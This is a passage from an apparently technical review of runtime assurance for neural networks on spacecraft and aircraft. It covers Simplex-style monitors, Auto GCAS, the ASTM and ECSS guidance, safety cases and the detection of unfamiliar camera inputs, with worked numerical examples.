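The recoverable region must also be accurate. In the docking example, it assumes the ship can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. Suppose one thruster is weak and the real figure is 0.015. If the switch acts at 1.88 metres and the network accelerates during the delay, the ship will cross the line at 0.12 metres per second. It would have needed 2.36 metres to stop at the line. Engineers can base the region on the weakest braking and strongest disturbances they expect, but the switch will then overrule the network earlier on every approach. The guarantee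 still fails if the real conditions are worse than the engineers expected.

The calculation should also include propellant. A network could stay well away from the station but waste propellant on small corrections until too little remained to brake. A monitor that checked only distance and speed would detect the problem too late.

The fallback has to work, and it has to end in a state where the spacecraft can safely stay. Stopping is enough for a car but often not for a spacecraft. According to the standard equations for two craft orbiting close together, a ship that stops directly ahead of or behind a station in the same orbit will stay there without thrust. If it stops 100 metres above the station in low orbit, it will drift more than 50 metres farther out in ten minutes. The positions where it can stay all lie on a line, and even there the slightest leftover speed starts a drift. The fallback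 therefore has to keep controlling the ship after it stops, or take it to an orbit that stays clear of the station.

Hobbs and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovery protection, which prevents one kind of accident, from reversionary protection, which can complete the mission. A lander close to the ground usually needs reversionary protection.

Sha requires the fallback to work despite every fault the designers have allowed for, which normally means verifying it before the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid verifying the fallback in advance. The fallback proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks the plan before the system needs it. If the fallback later fails to produce a good new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's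 case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The approach permits a much more capable fallback, but it depends heavily on the simulation that checks the plans.

The monitor needs to be independent of the network and simple enough to verify. If both get the distance from the same camera software, one error can make the network steer badly and the monitor approve the bad steering. Simplicity matters because engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the fallback are safe, which they cannot do for the network. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues state in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a steering error could kill a crew, the software that checks the steering has to meet the strictest standard.

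A small monitor can meet it. Gross and colleagues demonstrated this on a design for a shoebox-sized satellite in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control System* (2016). They gave each part of the design a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, then used software to check that the contracts together kept the system within its limits. For the docking, the rangefinder's contract might guarantee a distance correct to within five centimetres as long as the station is in view, and the monitor's contract would assume at least that accuracy. The proof would not apply if the ship turned and the station left the rangefinder's view.

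Finally, the untrusted controller must have no way to alter the monitor. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software. A network on the same computer could overwrite the monitor's memory or use so much processing time that a check came late. Separate computers prevent both problems, and strict, verified partitions within one computer can too. The network can also affect the monitor through the spacecraft, for example by turning the ship so that the rangefinder points at empty space. A cautious monitor would treat a lost measurement as a reason to switch.

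### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The most established example of runtime assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map, which makes it an implicit monitor. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

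In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed three times for a recovery while there was still time, but the only person who could act on the calls was unconscious. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

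Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the method works in service, but they cannot confirm the 98% figure because they don't include the crashes the system failed to prevent.

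The system's designers ranked its requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study of what counts as unnecessary, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to pull up. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was descending at 900 feet per second or more, so it would fall at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

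Auto GCAS also shows how much easier the problem is for an aircraft. The F-16 version needs only one manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training, and it ends with the aircraft flying level or climbing in open air. The hazard is well mapped, although the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it cannot avoid terrain missing from that database.

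Auto GCAS's response to its own faults would not suit a spacecraft controlled by a network. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery, which is sensible because a competent pilot is normally flying the aircraft. On an uncrewed cargo ship, the same rule would leave the network in control without a monitor. There, a monitor failure should trigger the fallback, provided that the fallback does not depend on the failed part.

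### The ASTM standard

Auto GCAS is the first worked example in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM wrote F3269 mainly for uncrewed aircraft, first published it in 2017, and lists the 2021 revision as active. The standard does not govern spacecraft, but its requirements cover much of what a docking system would need.

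The standard calls the untrusted part a "complex function". It can be a neural network, a commercial product without the usual development records, or a person. In the Auto GCAS example it is the pilot, since even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or unconscious. The trusted parts around the complex function are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

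Designers have to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which protection exists:

coverage = (conditions where a recovery function works) ∩ (conditions where a monitor detects misbehaviour)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose the cargo ship's braking program can handle speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, and its rangefinder works within 50 metres of the station. The network may then steer only when the ship is within both limits. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must either cover any gap with another monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there. The standard also requires designers to measure every delay between a sensor reading and a completed recovery, because errors in those delays directly cause errors in distances like the 1.88 metres above.

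Some of the other example systems have a last resort that a crewed spacecraft would lack. An autopilot that keeps learning in flight has conventional software as its first backup and the pilot as its second. A German cargo drone ends its own flight if it strays outside a permitted area, which is acceptable over empty land but not for a capsule with people inside.

ASTM hopes runtime assurance will let manufacturers improve a complex function after certification without repeating most of the approval process, since the protection around the function would stay the same. But its standard warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using it where a simple controller could do the whole job, because it adds cost and parts that can fail.

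Even with a good fallback, safety also depends on how often the network makes dangerous errors. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 times that the ship needs it. If the network makes a dangerous error in one docking out of three, the ship will hit the station about once in 3,000 dockings. If it makes one in 300 dockings, the rate falls to about once in 300,000. Engineers who rely on runtime assurance therefore still need evidence of the network's error rate.

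## Guidance for assuring a learned component

Space and aviation bodies have begun to set out the evidence engineers need about a learned component itself. Most of what they have published is advice, and the standards that will add requirements are still drafts or plans.

### Whether the European handbook applies

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) guides European space projects from choosing data to monitoring a network in flight. It begins with whether a project needs a network at all, and generally advises against one where equations already describe the system. It covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not A.

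Although the handbook leaves out category A, it may still cover some networks that could kill someone, because a suitable backup can lower a network's category. For example, if a conventional braking program could prevent a network from steering a cargo ship into a crewed station, the network would be in category B, which the handbook covers. The braking program would be in category A and would have to meet the conventional standards in full. However, ECSS also describes the excluded category as "life critical" functions, and steering towards a crewed station is one of those, so a project would need to agree on the interpretation with its customer before using this route.

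### Choosing and dividing the data

Engineers first define the operational design domain, which is the conditions in which the network has to work. For a docking camera, these might include distances from 1 to 50 metres and every sun angle the ship could meet. They then check that the data covers those conditions, especially the extremes, and look for missing values, wrong labels and bias. ECSS advises doing this before choosing a type of network, because the data may rule some types out.

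Real pictures are rarely available before a mission flies. Teams can simulate them, photograph models in a laboratory with the real camera, or make altered copies of the few real pictures they have. A laboratory camera has realistic electronics, but the light and temperature differ from those in space. Simulated pictures are easy to produce in any quantity, but a network trained on them approximates a simulation that is itself approximate. NASA warns that the errors compound and that engineers can lose track of the simulation's assumptions.

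The team divides the data into training, validation and test sets. It trains the network on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions, and uses the test set only once, to measure the chosen version. For fewer than 10,000 examples, ECSS gives 80-10-10 and 70-20-10 as common percentage splits. For more than a million, 98-1-1 becomes reasonable.

A safety claim depends on the number of test examples, and these percentages may give too few. Ten percent of 10,000 pictures is 1,000, and by the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 correct answers support an error rate no higher than about 3 in 1,000. The Mars landing system DIMES had to give a wrong speed less than once in 1,000 times, so a test set of that size could not have shown that it met the requirement. One percent of a million pictures would have been enough, as long as the pictures were independent.

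Information from the test set can also reach the network during training, which ECSS calls data leakage. This makes the results look better than they should. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second during a descent and an engineer shuffles them before dividing them into sets, almost every test picture will have a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The engineer can avoid this by assigning each whole descent to a single set. For a similar reason, altered copies belong in the training and validation sets but never in the test set.

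### Testing the network

A common score for networks that detect things is F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the network finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a rule of thumb, ECSS advises looking for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding networks that score below 0.8. But F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A boulder detector with 99% precision and 85% recall scores 0.91, although it misses 15 boulders in 100. A detector with 80% precision and 99% recall scores 0.88 but misses only 1 in 100, and is probably much safer for a lander with several landing sites to choose from. ECSS recognises this problem and recommends concentrating on recall where misses matter most.

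An average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. A network that makes 10 errors on 1,000 test pictures has an error rate of 1%, but if all 10 are among the 50 pictures with a low sun, its error rate in those conditions is 20%. ECSS therefore recommends "slicing", which means testing critical conditions separately and collecting more pictures of them if there are too few.

Robustness tests show how the network behaves when its inputs or weights are disturbed. Engineers can add the noise they expect from the camera, including the extra noise of an ageing sensor, or search for small input changes that produce wrong answers. They can also flip single bits in the stored weights, as radiation sometimes does in a spacecraft's memory. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than one part in a million, while flipping the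 highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

To find rare failures, ECSS suggests subset simulation, which concentrates the tests near the conditions where the system fails. Suppose engineers want to estimate how often a simulated docking ends in a collision. They run 1,000 approaches, keep the 100 that came closest to colliding, and generate 900 similar ones that came at least as close. They then keep the worst 100 of those 1,000 and repeat the process. Each round makes the condition ten times rarer, so if a tenth of the sixth group collide, the estimated probability is

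0.1<sup>6</sup> = 1 in 1,000,000

The method takes about 5,500 simulations, whereas ordinary testing would need about three million without a failure to support the same rate. It works best when the search can reach collisions by way of near misses. If the network fails suddenly, on one unusual pattern of shadows in an otherwise perfect approach, the search may never find that failure. The estimate also applies only to the simulator.

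Engineers often shrink a trained network by rounding its weights or removing some of them, so that it fits on the flight computer. ECSS advises retesting the network after shrinking it, including on the flight computer itself.

### Finding the ways it can fail

Failure-mode analysis considers how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. ECSS applies it to a network without looking inside. The network might not answer, answer late or answer wrongly, and its inputs might be incomplete or out of range. For a network that estimates distance during a docking, the analysis might include:

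| Failure | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The network stops producing distances | A timer starts the brakes |
| Late answer | The distance is two seconds old, so a ship moving at 0.2 m/s is 40 cm closer than it appears | A time stamp on every estimate |
| Impossible answer | The distance is negative | A range check |
| Plausible wrong answer | The network gives 5 m when the distance is 2 m | A separate rangefinder |

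A few lines of ordinary code can handle the first three failures. A range check might have saved Schiaparelli, whose software accepted a negative height. Handling the last failure, the most likely one for a network, requires another source of information.

ECSS recommends considering protection against any failure that could lose the mission or injure someone. It advises against using a second network for this ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML") because the same cause could make both fail.

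### The safety cage

ECSS recommends a safety cage, a set of conventional checks and responses around the network. Engineers choose a condition that the spacecraft must maintain to stay safe, then write rules that apply when it is about to break that condition. A rule may block a change, such as an engine starting, or force one, such as braking. The cage can include software, an electrical switch or a person with a veto. It must be tight enough to stop dangerous outputs but loose enough that the network is still worth using.

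A cage can be a Simplex system. If it predicts that the ship is about to leave the recoverable region and hands control to a verified braking program, it does what the Simplex decision module does. ECSS's advice on category B software is also similar to Sha's. The cage and the network should share as little hardware as possible, and a failure of the network should not spread to the cage.

But in several of ECSS's examples, the cage checks the information a network provides rather than where its commands could lead. In one, a network estimates a lander's height above the Moon so that the lander can time its braking. A less precise conventional program also estimates it, and the cage compares the two estimates. If the network gives 120 metres and the program gives 150, at least one is badly wrong, but the comparison does not show which. The cage therefore needs a rule for choosing between them.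 The rule may depend on whether the camera pictures resemble the training data, and ECSS suggests giving the conventional program priority as the lander nears the ground.

Simplex avoids this choice by requiring a trustworthy measurement of the spacecraft's state. Its guarantee is therefore stronger, but a cage can still be useful where no such measurement exists. ECSS also warns that a spacecraft may pass through other unsafe states while the cage is moving it to a safe one, and advises designers to examine those transitions. A correct Simplex design prevents this because its recoverable region excludes any state from which the handover is dangerous.

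For a rendezvous in orbit, ECSS describes a cage built on a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a prediction of the spacecraft's motion with new measurements. The filter calculates upper and lower limits for the distance. If the network's estimate falls outside them, the ship can ignore the network and use its other sensors, or back away. This should catch a sudden error, such as a jump from 20 metres to 30. A slow drift is harder to catch if the filter also uses the network's estimates, because its predictions will drift with them. To prevent this, the filter needs measurements from another sensor.

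ECSS also suggests using the cage during training, by adding a penalty to the training score as the network's outputs approach the cage's limits. This should make the network less likely to depend on the cage.

ECSS recommends monitoring the network after launch for changes in its inputs or performance, and retraining it on the ground instead of on board. Engineers can run new weights in shadow mode before relying on them. They can also give the new version a small share of the work at first, which suits a satellite that sorts thousands of pictures but not a lander, which lands only once.

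### From handbook to standard

ECSS plans to follow the handbook with a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*. In October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed it among new documents in production or planned. Unlike the handbook, a standard contains requirements that a customer can write into a contract.

The available verification tools may not be ready for strict requirements. The Spanish company GMV led a study for ESA that tried several of them. GMV's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023) reports that methods for verifying a network by itself worked only for particular designs, and that the tools were hard to use and not mature enough for industrial projects. Methods for verifying the whole system looked more promising. The study still proposed making formal verification mandatory for highly critical software,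 together with tests and a safety cage. Nobody had yet tried the proposed process on a real project.

A newer project is meant to provide that experience. ESA is funding the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space to develop a verification plan and software tools, and to apply them to three uses:

- finding anomalies in satellite telemetry
- navigating by camera
- observing the Earth

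The partners see this as a step towards extending the handbook and establishing an industry-wide standard. The three uses carry very different risks. A missed anomaly may leave a satellite with a fault that its operators could have corrected, while a misclassified picture of the Earth may only waste a scientist's time. Navigation by camera is closest to landing and docking, because an error can cause a collision. Success with the other two uses would therefore not be enough to justify a requirement for navigation.

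### NASA's advice

Until agency policy changes, NASA advises projects not to use AI in safety-critical roles without an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. This advice is in a handbook that NASA says offers practical guidance for meeting its software requirements, so a project that ignored it would not be breaking a rule. The project would still have to meet every applicable requirement of NPR 7150.2D and, on a crewed mission, get the approvals described earlier.

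The safety case should set out the hazards, how the project controls them, the conditions in which the system may operate and the risk that remains. NASA expects managers to review it at the project's main decision points. NASA also asks for an assessment of whether AI suits the task, a record of where the data came from, an analysis of security threats, and a test plan with pass marks set before the system goes into use. In operation, the system should monitor itself for unsafe behaviour and have "circuit breakers" that stop it.

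NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) covers chatbots and AI agents as well as frozen networks, so some of its advice does not suit spacecraft well. It contrasts the "dynamic and probabilistic nature" of AI with deterministic software, a distinction that does not always apply to frozen networks. It also recommends that a system decline to answer when its confidence is low. That worked for DIMES, which could leave the lander's sideways speed uncorrected. A network that triggers launch aborts cannot decline in the same way, because if it gives no answer, the crew stays on the rocket.

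Human oversight is a harder problem. NASA requires projects to maintain it, but lets them choose an arrangement with no person in the loop if they document the limits of the system's authority. For a lander 10 metres above the ground, oversight can only mean decisions people made before the descent and an automatic check during it. The handbook does not specify how good that check has to be, so whoever approves the safety case has to decide.

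### Aviation's rules for frozen networks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced the term "learning assurance". The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines it as work that gives confidence that the training data is correct and complete and that the network performs well on data it has not seen. EASA developed its approach partly through two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company building neural networks for aircraft. The second project ended in May 2021. EASA sorts AI systems into those that assist a person, those that work with a person, and those that act more independently. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory guidance for trustworthy AI.

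The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap sets out a direction for future work and imposes no requirements on manufacturers. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during use. It intends to begin with lower-risk uses and build on experience with them.

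Both agencies have taken part in work on a joint industry standard, which SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing as ARP6983 and ED-324. Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only levels C to E, and only networks frozen after learning from labelled examples. Manufacturers will not be able to use it where the hazard analysis calls for level A or B.

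The committee set this limit because the technology is new, but the amount of testing required also supports it. Authorities generally expect failures of the severity associated with level C to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours with 1,000 copies running at once. For catastrophic failures, the same number of copies would have to run for 342 years, as calculated earlier.

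The standard has taken longer than planned. ECSS's handbook gives 2023 as the planned publication date. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard would not cover a network that learned to dock by trial and error in a simulator, even if a docking accident could do little harm. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, uses rewards instead of labelled answers. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover it in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a report by June 2027 on what the standard would need to add.

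### A safety case built on a filter

The US military certifies aircraft against the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (October 2022) advised programme offices on adapting these criteria, mainly the section on computers and software, for AI that supports safety-critical functions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) developed a safety case for a neural network that controls a vehicle through a safety filter. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the work.

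The conventional argument has two parts:

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe system

With a filter, it has three:

partly verified controller + verified filter + verified vehicle → safe system

This helps only if the properties in the second version are easier to verify. The team reviewed the handbook's sections on system safety and on computers and software, and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet in the usual way. Criterion 14.3.3 requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function.

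The main claim in their safety case is that the combined system stays safe even when the network issues an unsafe command. It means that each command leaving the filter keeps the vehicle within its safety limits, both immediately and for as long as the system stays in control. The argument then divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly:

| Claim | Main evidence | What it rests on |
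|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the filter on time | Analysis of the design and its timing | Runtime assurance |
| The filter can find a safe command in every cycle | Published proofs, analysis of computing cost | Runtime assurance |
| The filter's formulas express the right safety limits | Written limits, derivations, expert review, official sign-off | Runtime assurance |
| The limits never require contradictory commands | Mathematical analysis | Runtime assurance |
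| The vehicle responds as the formulas assume | Detailed simulation, limits on disturbances | Runtime assurance and vehicle |
| The system works in typical and extreme scenarios | Simulation and tests | Network and runtime assurance together |
| Hazards outside the filter's limits are under control | Evidence from outside this argument | Largely the network |

In the docking example, the safety limit is the line the ship may not cross, and the filter's formula is the margin *h*. The weak thruster in the previous section would make the claim about how the vehicle responds false, and the ship would then cross the line even if every other claim in the table were true. Most of the effort therefore goes into the models behind the filter. Rowanhill and colleagues list 51 pieces of evidence, and the largest group is proofs, equations and other mathematical analysis. The core argument does not depend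 on evidence about the training data or the network's accuracy.

The network still matters for any hazard the filter does not cover. For example, a network could waste propellant while staying well away from the station and still satisfy every distance limit. The team therefore accepts that the argument only partly meets criterion 14.3.3, though they consider it fully suitable for criterion 15.2.3. They applied the argument to an abstract design and did not have time to analyse other relevant sections of the handbook, including the one on control behaviour. A programme with a real aircraft would have to supply the evidence and persuade the certifying authority to accept it.

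### A safety case built on the network

A filter of this kind cannot check whether a network has recognised a fire. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for arguing that the learned component itself is safe enough. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues applied it to a network that detects wildfires from a small satellite. The hazards include missing a fire and reporting it in the wrong place, either of which could delay firefighters or send them to the wrong area.

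AMLAS starts from the whole system's safety requirements and has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and an argument for why that evidence is good enough. For example, a requirement to find fires above a certain size might become a minimum detection rate at each size. The data would then have to include fires of those sizes under thin cloud, beside bright rock and at different times of day. The team would verify the network on pictures its developers had not used, and test it again as part of the satellite.

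If the training data contained no fires under thin cloud, the argument for the fire detector would have a serious gap. A similar omission from a docking controller's training data would not weaken the filter's protection against collision. The argument for the fire detector is also more statistical. It can support a claim that the network finds a certain share of fires in stated conditions, but it cannot guarantee that the network will find the next one.

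A spacecraft may need both kinds of argument. A lander could rely on a filter to limit its descent, but the claim that the chosen ground is free of boulders would need an argument like the one for the fire detector. That claim would hold only while the ground resembled the pictures engineers used to test the network.

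## Learned perception and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A lander that relies on a network to find boulders needs a way to detect, during the descent, that the ground does not resemble the pictures engineers tested the network on. Steering commands are easier to check, because the switches and filters described earlier can test them against physics, assuming the distance and speed they use are correct. If a network estimates that distance from a camera image, or judges which ground is safe, the lander may have nothing on board to check the result against.

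*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional monitors work well where engineers can measure the system's state, but that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

Judging from a single image whether ground is safe to land on is difficult even when the training and test sites are on the same body. *Deep Monocular Hazard Detection for Safe Small Body Landing* (2023) describes networks trained on three of the four candidate landing sites for OSIRIS-REx, NASA's asteroid-sampling mission. On the fourth site, the networks' maps of safe and unsafe ground were a little over 69% accurate before the researchers discarded uncertain predictions. Accepting unsafe ground is more dangerous than rejecting safe ground, and *Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous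 Safe Planetary Landing* (2021) points out that it can be catastrophic.

### From synthetic to real pictures

Engineers can measure part of the problem before a flight by training a network on synthetic pictures and testing it on real photographs. The standard data set for this, SPEED+, contains about 60,000 synthetic pictures of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical mockup. Some photographs use soft light to imitate sunlight reflected from Earth, and the others use a harsh beam to imitate direct sunlight.

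*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) reviews a 2019 competition that used an earlier version of the data. The ten best entries had errors between 2.7 and 40 times larger on real pictures than on synthetic ones. The winner was chosen on synthetic pictures, but its error was 40 times larger on real ones, where it did worse than the runner-up.

Dolgov also trained a deliberately simple network on 28,000 synthetic pictures. Its estimates of Tango's orientation were off by an average of 18 degrees on new synthetic pictures, 67 degrees on photographs in soft light and 88 degrees on photographs in harsh light. Random guesses would be off by about 126 degrees on average. Varying the brightness of the training pictures and adding blur, noise and glare reduced the soft-light error to 57 degrees but made no reliable difference in harsh light. Harsh light produces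 hard shadows and bright glints, which these alterations do not imitate well.

Better methods close much more of the gap, so these figures do not show how well a flight system would perform. *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) describes one remedy, adding a few labelled real pictures to the training data. A mission to an object that nobody has photographed up close would have no such pictures.

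### Comparing the answer with something else

The most direct defence is a different kind of sensor. Suppose a camera network's distance estimates typically err by 20 centimetres and a laser rangefinder's by 5. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two should typically be

√(20² + 5²) ≈ 21 cm

so a disagreement of more than about 60 centimetres is a good reason to raise an alarm. The comparison misses smaller errors, and it can miss large ones if both sensors are looking at a solar panel instead of the docking port. A simple rangefinder also cannot check the network's estimate of orientation. More capable sensors can, but engineers often choose a single camera because it is light, cheap and uses little power.

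A system can check whether its distance estimates are consistent over time without an extra sensor. A ship closing at 0.2 metres per second cannot be 20 metres away in one picture and 15 metres away in the next, taken a second later. But this check cannot detect a constant error, because if every estimate is two metres too long, the estimates still shrink at the right rate.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the geometry within a single image with a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network locates the four corners of a runway and predicts the likely size of its errors. Conventional software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match those corners to the runway's known shape. The corners supply eight coordinates,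 but position and orientation take only six numbers, so one bad corner usually results in a poor fit.

In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, an error that no position of the aircraft could explain. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation pictures, the misfits were clearly larger than normal.

The false-alarm rate depends on how accurately the network predicts its own errors. If its predictions are right, the total squared misfit, measured in units of the predicted errors, exceeds a threshold *T* with probability e<sup>−*T*/2</sup>. A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000. Valentin and colleagues found that the predicted errors would need to be about 20% larger to match the real ones. Without that correction, the squared misfit would be 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the same threshold would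 give about one false alarm in 120.

The method also cannot detect an error if all the corners are wrong in the same way and perfectly fit a different aircraft position.

### NASA's runway centreline study

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, combined consistency checks with limits on the conditions in which a network may operate. The system steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple conventional controller uses those estimates to steer.

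Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested two trained networks in a flight simulator, setting the limit for success at 40 feet from the centreline. Each run took about three minutes, so they could not try every combination of conditions. Their software used earlier results to choose each new test, focusing on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

The network tested at different times of day had been trained only on pictures taken at 9 a.m. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, then got worse after 2 p.m. By mid-afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. Dirt on the lens caused trouble only in certain places. The first network failed when dirt covered critical parts of the picture. The second was less sensitive to dirt but performed worse overall.

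The team turned these findings into rules for a conventional monitor:

- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.
- The network's outputs may not jump wildly or stay exactly the same for long.
- An aircraft already near the edge may not keep pointing away from the centreline for more than, for example, 10 seconds.
- If dirt covers a critical part of the picture, the second network takes over from the first.

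If neither network is suitable, a trusted fallback takes control. The monitor also uses satellite navigation, although He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified.

A rule based on the time of day can reliably flag afternoon shadows, and engineers can verify it easily. But they could write that rule only because they had tested the system in the afternoon and found the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensors and surroundings as well as the network, which helps with known problems like this one. To detect conditions that nobody has listed, engineers need a more general measure of unfamiliarity.

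### Measuring unfamiliarity

A monitor that estimates whether a network is performing well or has met conditions outside its tested range is called a watchdog, and engineers tested one in orbit in 2026. Many such monitors use the network's features, which are the numbers it calculates just before its final answer. If *z* is the list of features for a new picture, a common detector calculates

*D* = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)

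Here *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> is the average feature list for training pictures of kind *c*, such as boulders, and *Σ* describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. *D* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest kind, and the detector raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and a picture differs from the average by 1 in each. The first difference adds only 0.25 to *D*, because that feature often varies by that much, while the second adds 100.

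The detector can use only features that the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Given a picture of a dog and one of a familiar kind, this detector would rate the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A lander's network might similarly have no feature that separates firm ground from loose dust. Using the network's confidence instead does not solve this, because a network can confidently classify a dog as a cat.

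Another approach is to predict what the camera should see and measure how far the actual image differs. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), a model that had never seen a second visiting vehicle was given 25 normal approaches and 20 in which a Dragon capsule was already docked. It classified all but one of the 45 correctly (98%). The test shows that the idea can work, but it is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in the 25 normal approaches, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

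### When most alarms are false

Real unfamiliar pictures may be rare, which makes even a good detector's alarms hard to trust. Suppose 1 picture in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of these with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million pictures, the results would be:

| | Unfamiliar pictures | Familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would require testing about 30,000 independent familiar pictures without a false alarm.

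A cargo ship that takes one picture a second during a ten-minute approach would have about six false alarms. If the ship backed away at every alarm, and the alarms were independent, only about one approach in 400 would reach the station. Waiting for three alarms in a row would help less than it would if alarms were independent, because successive pictures show nearly the same scene and a false alarm is likely to repeat. It would also delay the response by two seconds, during which a ship closing at 0.2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres.

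An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Suppose that ignoring a real alarm during a lunar landing would kill the crew half the time, and aborting would kill them once in 1,000. Ignoring an alarm would then kill the crew about once in 200 times, so aborting is roughly five times safer. But if the detector checks 100 independent pictures during the descent, about 63% of landings would be aborted under this policy. A crew might well switch the detector off, as F-16 pilots can with Auto GCAS.

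The detector is much more useful if an alarm triggers something less drastic than an abort, such as ignoring one picture or slowing down. A Mars lander under its parachute cannot abort, so an alarm helps only if the lander has another way to choose its landing site.

### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers

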